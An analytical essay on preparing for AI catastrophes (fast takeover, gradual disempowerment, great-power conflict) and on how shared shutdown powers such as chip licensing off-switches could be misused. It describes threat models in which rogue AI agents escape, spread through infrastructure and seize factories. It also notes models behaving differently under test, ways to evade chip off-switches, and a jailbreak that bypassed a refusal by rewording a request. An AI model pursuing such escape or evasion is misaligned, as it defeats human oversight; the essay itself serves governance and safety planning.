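# Conflicts between coordination capabilities for different AI catastrophe scenarios

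## Three AI catastrophe scenarios and what each requires of coordination

Researchers and officials are preparing for several different catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI). In one, an AI system escapes human control and seizes power within days or weeks. In another, people gradually lose their say over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that gave them that say. In a third, AI systems stay mostly obedient, and the danger comes from the rival states that own them.

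No company or government can deal with any of these scenarios alone. A program that copies itself will cross borders, a country that slows its own use of AI loses business to its neighbors, and peace requires both sides to keep it. Much of the preparation therefore consists of coordination capabilities, which are things that several actors can do together because they prepared for them, such as stopping AI systems, sharing warnings or checking that everyone keeps to an agreement. Some of these capabilities work against each other. If several governments could stop any large data center at short notice, they would be better able to deal with a runaway AI system, but each could also use that ability against the others. How serious such conflicts are depends on how fast events move in each scenario, who notices them and who can act.

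### Fast takeover

A fast takeover is a scenario in which an AI system escapes human control and gains decisive power within hours to weeks. The idea owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* asked how quickly a machine of roughly human ability might become far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives Bostrom's three speeds: minutes to days for a fast transition, months or years for a moderate one, decades or centuries for a slow one. Bostrom models the speed as a ratio:

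Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI system does much of the research on its own successor, the effort grows with the system's ability. Ability rises exponentially if effort grows in proportion to it and recalcitrance stays constant, but it may rise much more slowly if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Even after a rapid gain in ability, the system would still have to get hold of computers, money, machines or people to seize power.

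*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a concrete version, which the research organization RAND wrote for a series of crisis exercises. A cyberattack hits the United States through driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later it learns that the attackers were AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) acting on nobody's orders. By then the agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

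RAND ran this exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with current and former officials and policy analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. In every run the players wanted to shut down the infected machines but judged that the government would struggle to do so. It would have needed help from the companies that build and operate the machines, some of them abroad, and it had no plan for getting that help quickly. The players also wanted a way to analyze AI models quickly and a back channel to Beijing. In one run they pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communication networks needed for any joint response. The exercise offers some evidence of which capabilities experienced people would want and find missing, but none that such an attack is likely, because the designers wrote the attack into the script.

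Studies of real emergency planning describe similar gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. It found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Without a threshold, officials would have to argue about whether they faced an emergency while it unfolded. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response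 Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Even a prompt order to stop may not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that switching a system off works when people can identify the dangerous activity in time, when it runs on machines they can reach, and when the interruption does not create a greater hazard. Agents that had spread through hospitals and power grids could fail to meet any of these conditions. Responding to a fast takeover therefore depends on quick detection, authority that the parties have agreed on beforehand, and a practical means of stopping systems that belong to many owners.

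### Gradual loss of control

In a gradual loss of control, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the argument most fully. People control large institutions partly through explicit means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because those institutions need them. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and officials, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over labor and thought in each of these areas, both kinds of control weaken, even if no AI system rebels.

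In an invented example, a mid-sized democracy lets AI systems process tax returns, then draft the budget, then advise ministers. Firms that keep human managers lose customers to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of national income, and the government comes to depend on taxes from a few highly automated companies, so ministers have less reason to care what workers think. AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Elections still take place on schedule. There is never an emergency, and by the time a majority wants to turn back, nobody knows how to run pensions, hospitals and courts without AI.

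Statisticians, journalists and trade unions might each notice part of the loss of human influence. Almost everyone could do a little about it, but no one could do much, because a firm or country that holds back alone falls behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination and for measures that track human influence over time.

An emergency power would be the wrong instrument for gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher's taxonomy classes it as an "accidental" loss of control and recommends circuit breakers for that whole group. These are automatic interventions, like trading halts on a stock exchange, that break a harmful chain of events and then reset. They suit automated systems that drive each other into a spiral, but not dependence on AI, because a country that can no longer run its hospitals without AI has no earlier state to return to. Gruetzemacher's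 own description of the problem also includes a society that cannot collectively decide to switch the systems off. And if the harm is that people no longer make decisions, giving special powers to a small committee adds to it.

Gradual loss instead calls for open measurement over decades, independent critics who can challenge the figures, and public choice about where AI should not replace people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that the loss would proceed as smoothly as the scenario assumes. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual loss include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that checks it, and that they describe a society drifting toward catastrophe without real opposition. Historically, people have interpreted what was happening to them, organized and fought back, so the path may branch, reverse or jump. This is a good objection to the forecast,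 but it weakens the case for measurement less, because people need to see a trend in order to resist it.

### Multipolar AI conflict

Multipolar AI conflict is a scenario in which rival states or blocs with powerful AI coerce, sabotage or fight one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects great powers to act to disable any rival project that could produce an AI system strong enough to dominate them, because the rival could use the system to dictate terms or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper proposes turning this prospect into a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters each state from pursuing such a project.

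In a second invented example, the intelligence service of one great power reports that a rival's leading AI system has begun to improve itself far faster than anyone expected. The report may be wrong. Ministers believe they have a few weeks to act, and they order a cyberattack on the rival's data centers. The rival cannot tell whether this is a limited strike or the start of a larger war, so it launches its own cyberattack and raises the alert level of its nuclear forces. After years of tension, the crisis unfolds over a few days. Only intelligence officers and a handful of leaders know what is happening, and those on each side have only about half the information.

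Such a crisis combines several causes of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that military AI leaves less time for decisions. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides may go to war believing they can win. And if the side that is behind expects a sudden leap, it has a reason to strike early. The paper also gives reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction, a cyberattack may not end a rival's program, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary dramatically, with Hendrycks and co-authors at the high end and a group of RAND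 researchers at the low end.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when the gains from breaking it may far outweigh any embarrassment. It also has to survive changes of government and changes in leaders' aims. Public pledges are weak on both counts. Measures that leave the country unable to carry out the threat are stronger, but much harder to put in place. The task is easier if the adversary is unsure whether AI can give a country that much power, because modest reassurance may then be enough to keep it from attacking.

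Deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The report cites the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly reconnaissance planes over each other's territory.

The United States and China took a first step on communication in September 2026 by agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments also announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two presidents' summit that week ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). A channel carries messages quickly, but whether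 the other side believes them depends on earlier restraint and reassurance.

### The demands side by side

| | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What coordination must supply | Quick detection, prior authority, means to stop systems | Open long-run measurement, independent criticism, public choice | Restraint, reassurance, secure communication |
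| Speed | Action within hours or days | Regular review over years and decades | Years of trust-building, then enough delay in a crisis to check the facts |
| Secrecy | High for detection methods and containment plans, which the AI system might read | Low, so that outsiders can check data and methods | Mixed: military secrets stay protected, while intentions and limits must be visible to the rival |
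| Reach | Every network and data center where copies could run | The economy, the state and culture in many countries | A few rival governments, their armed forces and their AI projects |
| Who decides | A small group with a mandate from before the crisis | The public, through elections, legislatures and courts | The leaders of each rival state, none of whom can bind the others |

The requirements in the rows on speed and on who decides conflict most. A group small enough to act within an hour is too small to represent the public in deciding how much of the economy to automate. In a crisis between rivals, being ready to act within an hour is also dangerous.

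### Compute, model weights and the usual point of control

Most proposals for controlling AI target compute, the chips and data centers on which developers train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds. Anyone who obtains the file of finished weights can easily copy it, and nobody can recall the copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) stresses that if weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. However, anyone with a copy still needs physical chips to run it.

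*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, explains why computing power is a practical target for governance. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which draw so much power that a developer can hardly hide them. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas nobody can withhold an idea that is already published. Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance. A few companies, and at some stages only one, dominate chip design, manufacturing and the supply of the machines that manufacturers need. In the thirteen years before the report, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months.

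Heim and colleagues acknowledge that control over chips has limits. Better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and some specialized models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Control over chips therefore works best against the few largest projects, where a fast takeover or an arms race would most likely begin. It is much less effective against a gradual loss of control, which grows out of millions of ordinary uses, because a register of chips would not show, for example, whether government ministers still read the budget themselves.

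### How the capabilities conflict

MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 names four catastrophic outcomes that governance must avoid: loss of control, misuse of AI by malicious or reckless people, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which society gets stuck with harmful conditions or values. Any solution must avoid all four. An off switch for the world's AI controlled by a single state, for example, might protect well against loss of control but very poorly against war and lock-in. MIRI favors an off switch, followed by a long halt to the most advanced development, and thinks the risk of lock-in is relatively low if many countries build the switch together. It also concedes that any safe path gives fewer parties control over the course of AI.

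Capabilities that serve one scenario can come into conflict with another in three ways:

- The same tool does harm in another scenario: a joint shutdown power, by which several parties can stop AI systems or chips that belong to one of them, could halt a runaway system in peacetime and cripple a rival's economy in a war.
- Two scenarios need opposite settings of one tool: officials who track an AI system that may be reading their messages would keep their warning data secret, while citizens who want to judge a slow loss of influence need such data in public.
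- Building the tool changes who holds power: an agency that records who uses the world's AI chips, in order to catch a hidden training project, gains a hold over everyone who depends on those chips, whether or not it ever finds one.

These problems call for different remedies. Safeguards on use may be enough when the problem is that someone could misuse a tool. They don't help when two scenarios require opposite settings of the same tool, because even an honest operator has to choose one setting or build two tools. If a tool shifts power merely by existing, the safeguards have to be in place before anyone builds it.

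### Preparing before the scenario is known

The equipment for a coordinated halt has to be prepared before it is clear which danger will materialize. Barnett and colleagues, also at MIRI, rated the technical readiness of the measures such a halt would need. In their 2025 ratings, tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers present no technical hurdle, but chips that report their own location lack even a working prototype. They also expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and every chip sold without such features is one more that somebody has to find later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI progress speeds up sharply, there will be no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

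The slower preparations also have to start before they are needed. Nobody can show that human influence has declined without figures from before the decline, and a state that first promises restraint in the middle of a crisis has no record to back the promise. Because the choice has to come early, preparations that help in one scenario without doing harm in the others are especially valuable.

One scenario may also lead to another. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between states encourages each to cut corners on safety, which leads to loss of control. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI system might send its own code to weaker governments and offer to help them dominate the world, which would turn a takeover into an international conflict within days. Jedlička expects the slow replacement of people to provoke major social conflict, possibly well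 before the most powerful systems arrive.

The players in RAND's exercise faced this difficulty during the first week of the crisis, when they did not know who had attacked. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. But if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. They judged that they could hardly do both.

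## How a shared off-switch becomes a weapon between rivals

A joint shutdown power would have helped the players in RAND's exercise stop the infected machines. If China shared that power, it could also have stopped machines in the United States during the same crisis. The danger depends on what the power can stop and who controls it.

### Levels of shutdown

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. American policymakers have recently proposed similar "kill switches" for AI, and some proposals would let officials order their use. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines how these could work. An AI system depends on many layers of technology, from the electricity supply to the software through which customers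 reach it, and people can intervene at each layer. The organization with technical control of a layer may be neither its developer nor its owner.

| Level | What someone can do there | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Close an account, restrict the interface that customers' programs use, or withdraw the model | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | One user's work, or the work of every customer |
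| Network | Block one internet address, or cut the links between many | Internet providers, cloud companies, data center operators | Other traffic over the same addresses and links |
| Chip | Disconnect the chip, or withhold a permission that it needs | The operator, or whoever can grant the permission | Every job on that chip |
| Data center | Limit the connections between chips, or close the site | The operator | The work of all the site's customers, including ordinary business |
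| Power | Reduce or cut the electricity supply | The utility or grid operator, unless the site has its own generators | The whole site, and perhaps its neighbors |

Each level offers precise and broad options. Broader actions may do more collateral damage, so Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to look for the least disruptive measure that halts the incident. Different incidents also need different measures. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can restrict access or a network operator can block the criminal's address. If an AI agent has escaped from a test environment without its developer's knowledge, organizations may have to coordinate several broad measures at once to stop it.

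There is no red button that would turn AI off, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies can switch off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines. Cutting the power looks simpler, and *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* lists emergency curtailment and physical shutdown mechanisms as options. It also mentions that a data center could avoid these by generating its own electricity.

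Before officials can give a sensible order, they need to know where the incident comes from, who owns the right switch, how to reach that owner and how to check that the measure worked. In a fast takeover, finding this out could take all the available time. A switch inside the chips is attractive because it avoids most of these questions. Whoever controls it does not have to find the machines or win their owners' cooperation, which also makes it useful against an unwilling rival.

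### A chip that needs permission to run

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes such a switch in detail. A chip would work only while it had a valid operating license, a signed permission that expires. A key holder, a party whose signature counts toward running or stopping the chips, would sign with a private key, using public key cryptography. The manufacturer would wire the matching public key permanently into the chip. Anyone with the public key can use it to check signatures but not to forge them.

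Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks. Every block would go through the same cycle independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance, a count of the operations it may still permit, stands at zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that serves only once. The chip's owner passes it to the key holder.
3. The key holder signs a license for that particular nonce and sends it back.
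4. The block checks the signature. If it is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls until a new license arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old license. Each nonce is 128 bits long, and for a million chips, the chance that a new one matches any license from the previous five years is below one in a trillion trillion.

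The large number of blocks protects against physical tampering. Each block controls a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and if a few blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong. A thief would therefore have to disable most of the thousands of blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie intends the design for future chips, and it would not apply to those already in use.

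In Petrie's design, chips stop when they no longer receive permission from the key holder, as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. The key holder never sends a command to stop, because someone who had stolen chips could keep them in a shielded building without an internet connection, where no signal would reach them.

Stopping chips by withholding licenses takes time, because they keep running until they use up their allowance. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not interrupt legitimate work. Suppose licenses last three days and owners renew them at evenly spread times. If the key holder stopped signing, half of the chips would still be running 36 hours later. One-hour licenses would stop every chip within the hour, which would be much better for countering a fast takeover. But a network fault of that length would also stop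 every chip, and a hostile key holder could do damage before anyone had time to object.

### How the same device coerces

Chips stop in the same way whether the key holder has detected a runaway AI system, wants to force a concession or has lost its keys. License requests would probably come through the chips' owners, so the key holder could keep signing licenses for some owners and refuse others. Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. If each batch went to a different country, separate keys would also make it easier to stop only one country's chips.

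Even a state without keys could cause a shutdown. Petrie points out that an attacker could disable the chips permanently by destroying every copy of the keys, or could cut the link to the key holder so that the chips stop receiving licenses. Countermeasures include backup keys in several places, satellite links and a rule that several independent parties must sign together. This rule also makes the keys harder to steal, but it leaves open how many parties should have to agree.

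The switch can shift the balance between two states. In a hypothetical case, State A has 100 units of compute, 90 of them on chips with the switch, while State B has 40 units, only 10 of them on such chips.

| Illustration | A's working compute | B's working compute | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shutdown | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| All chips with the switch stop | 10 | 30 | 25% |
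| Only A's chips with the switch stop | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Only B's chips with the switch stop | 100 | 30 | 77% |

A full trigger turns A's lead of 100 to 40 into a deficit of 10 to 30. B therefore gains from a false shutdown, one that somebody orders by mistake or for advantage when there is no real emergency. It gains even if the switch treats both states alike. The general rule, where *a* and *b* are the shares of each state's compute that carry the switch, is:

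Ratio after a full trigger = A × (1 − *a*) ÷ (B × (1 − *b*))

The ratio stays at 2.5 to 1 only if *a* and *b* are equal. If both states had the switch on 75 percent of their compute, a full trigger would leave A with 25 units and B with 10. Negotiators could therefore remove B's gain by requiring equal shares, but they would have to know each state's total compute, including any it has hidden.

A false alarm also hurts B, which loses a quarter of its own compute. In quiet years, when B mostly wants economic output, that loss would outweigh the advantage over its rival. Shortly before a war, B's leaders may care much more about relative strength, and a few days of advantage could be enough to justify the loss. The temptation to misuse the switch is therefore greatest in a multipolar AI conflict, when the parties are also least able to check each other's claims about an emergency.

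The imbalance gives both states a reason to strike first. B does best if it triggers the switch before A has moved its most important work to other chips. If A's ministers suspect that B is about to trigger it, they have a reason to attack B's data centers while A still has 100 units to attack with. A few ambiguous intelligence reports might be enough to start a war, even if neither government wants one.

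B can also benefit from the off-switch without stopping any chips. It might demand that A lift its sanctions or withdraw its ships, while hinting that B's experts have seen worrying signs in A's AI systems. This implied threat of a shutdown is believable because B would lose little by carrying it out.

Over time, A will want chips without the switch. If it moves 20 of its units to such chips, a full trigger leaves 30 units on each side and B loses its advantage. But 60 of the world's 140 units would then keep running during a shutdown, up from 40, giving a runaway AI system 50% more compute to survive on. A's protection against B thus makes it more likely that a shutdown in a real emergency will fail to stop the systems in time.

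*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how such power arises. Global networks such as international finance tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can cut off its adversaries, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. Banks set it up for convenience, but in 2012, under pressure from the United States and Europe, it disconnected Iranian banks. Russia and China have since built their own payment systems, much as A builds chips without the switch.

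An organization that signed licenses for the world's AI chips would be a hub of this kind from its first day. A switch that no state could operate alone would be harder to abuse than SWIFT, but several states could still act together against another, as the United States and Europe did against Iran.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly one state can cut foreigners off from advanced AI by restricting access to models, without any special hardware. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, under an export control directive, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could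 not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

The order rested on laws that Congress wrote mainly for the export of goods and technology. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but open to doubt, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on June 23, saying that losing access was making its business less viable.

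The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rozenshtein relays the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the order was a last resort after the company refused.

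Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. In an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, Elly Rostoum reports that the company also complained that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Anthropic had also shown the research to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to review flawed code for security problems, and the model refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it did. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders do this kind of work every day.

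Moussouris's assessment is the more specific of the two, but Moussouris is an expert whom Anthropic had approached. Rasser notes that it is unclear whether a third party validated Amazon's claim. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. An outside observer therefore could not tell whether the order was a security measure, a reprisal or both. A foreign government would face the same uncertainty if its chips stopped working during a crisis.

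The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and users began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which may not have reassured foreign users.

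The order alarmed European politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, wrote that a nation which depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, so the order weakened their defenses as well. It also describes a presidential memorandum from the week before the order, which instructs American security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. The United States was thus unwilling to accept for its own forces the kind of dependence that the order exposed in its allies.

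The case is strong evidence that one state can cut off foreign users of American AI within hours and without consulting them. It is much weaker evidence about joint shutdown powers. One government gave the order and one company obeyed it, so the case did not test whether several states could agree on a shutdown or prevent an improper one. It also did not involve an AI takeover, since the government feared that people would misuse the models, and the models did not resist withdrawal.

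Rasser proposes a new agency with a range of remedies: a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, restricted access for more serious problems, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. The agency would review the evidence within 72 hours and publish its reasons within 30 days. This would probably have prevented a worldwide cutoff over a disputed jailbreak. It would help the French less, because they would still depend on an American agency, though a more predictable one. Rasser hopes allies would join the system through mutual recognition of security reviews, and warns that unpredictable cutoffs push foreign customers toward Chinese models.

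### Chip tracking and the fear of a hidden switch

Tracking exported chips is a milder measure, but it also raises suspicion of American control. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Exporters could show where their chips are through inspections, company attestations or "pings". In a ping, a chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

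A tracked chip can still run anywhere, so tracking alone is not an off-switch, but the two ideas were linked from the start. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, originally planned a bill that would both require tracking and prevent chips from starting up without a proper export license. In July of that year, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

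Nvidia says its AI processors "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", according to a company statement in PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. No public evidence contradicts this. Still, the Chinese concern has some technical basis, because Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch that would use security hardware in existing chips and need only new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. A buyer can take a sample of chips apart and look for suspicious circuits, but that offers little protection against a later software update.

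Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, partly addresses this fear. It provides that nothing in the section directs the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". But it does not ban such mechanisms. It also requires the secretary to study ways of preventing unauthorized use and allows stronger requirements after the study. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the act as more restrictive, with a prohibition on features that could disable a chip without due process.

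Huizenga's text also covers only chips outside the United States, which makes sense for catching smugglers. But if a later administration turned the tracking mechanism into an off-switch, only foreign data centers would be exposed to it. The United States would then be in B's position in the illustration of A and B.

In the United States, the public argument has mostly been about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The Center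 for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes already exist on H100 chips.

Nvidia has since voluntarily moved some way toward tracking. Its location software was at first optional for operators, but on November 30, 2026, the company announced that specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

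At the start of December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passage. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group. Leaders of both chambers later agreed to attach it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for this on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He had not signaled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chinese government had denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

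A government that distrusts chip tracking is unlikely to accept an off-switch from the same supplier. Using tracking to prevent smuggling may therefore make it harder to agree on joint shutdown later, even if no American official ever intends to stop a foreign chip.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the power to disable a rival's AI promotes stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM, their term for deterrence by threatened sabotage, already describes the great powers' position because AI projects are easy to sabotage. A state could start with spying and covert interference in a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack the data centers.

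On this view, B's ability to cut A from 100 units to 10 in the illustration would protect both states. A would not try to use its lead to dictate terms, and B, confident that it could stop such an attempt, would have no reason to act early. The argument works only if B can recognize the attempt in time, if using its power does not start a war, and if A cannot defend itself. Critics doubt each of these conditions.

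Detection is difficult because the dangerous step may look like ordinary work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would have to judge a rival's progress from indirect signs. Data centers and chip purchases are visible, but a better training method may leave no trace outside the laboratory. B could miss a real bid for dominance or see one where none exists. Suppose A starts 20 large, harmless training runs a year, and B's analysts have an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance. B would then average one false alarm a year, with a 64 percent chance of at least one in any given year.

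Acting on such an alarm could lead to war. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. The comparison is loose because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so a state that is never attacked never has to carry out its threat. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, in peacetime and on uncertain evidence, and its target may have nuclear weapons. An off-switch would be less violent than a missile and easier to reverse. Each use would therefore be less likely to provoke a war, but leaders would also be more willing to use it on weak evidence.

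A licensing switch shares one stabilizing feature with nuclear weapons. B does not need its own chips to withhold signatures, so it could still retaliate after A had stopped those chips, if its keys survived. If both states knew this, neither could expect to escape a response by moving first. The keys would then become the most important targets.

The third difficulty is defense. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a cyberattack would end a rival's program, and the target can make that harder by spreading its work over many sites, keeping copies of its models' weights and using chips without the switch. As these defenses improve, B's threat weakens, and B has a reason to carry it out while it still can. Supporters of MAIM can fairly answer that states will have the means and the motive for sabotage whether or not anyone calls it a doctrine, and that an understanding about when to expect it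 would be safer than none. But states would still protect their projects, and a data center that can withstand a foreign attack can also withstand foreign governments' attempts to stop an AI system that its owner no longer controls.

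## Who may order a shutdown, and how many must agree

Governments that still wanted a joint shutdown power would have to decide who may use it. If one key holder can stop the chips alone, disagreement between governments cannot delay the response to a runaway AI system, but any key holder can also stop the chips by mistake or to gain an advantage. If every key holder has to agree, none can abuse the power alone, but a single hesitant government can block a shutdown in an emergency. Rules that prevent false shutdowns therefore make it more likely that the chips will not stop in time in a real emergency.

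Armed forces have a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) calls it the "always/never" problem, because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without such an order. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer from firing a missile also stops a loyal one if an attack has killed everyone who knows the code. Giving commanders authority in advance would let them retaliate after such an attack, but they could also start a war by mistake.

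The comparison with a nuclear launch has limits. American officers answer to one president, whereas governments that share a shutdown power have no common superior. A nuclear launch is also irreversible, but chips can be restarted after a mistaken shutdown if the shutdown has not already led to a war.

### Five key holders

In an invented example, five governments each hold a key. In a real emergency, each decides in time to stop the chips with probability 0.8. In a false alarm, each wrongly wants a shutdown with probability 0.1. They decide independently. The chance that at least *k* of the five agree, when each agrees with probability *p*, is:

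P(at least *k*) = sum, for *i* from *k* to 5, of C(5, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>5 − *i*</sup>

C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* governments out of five.

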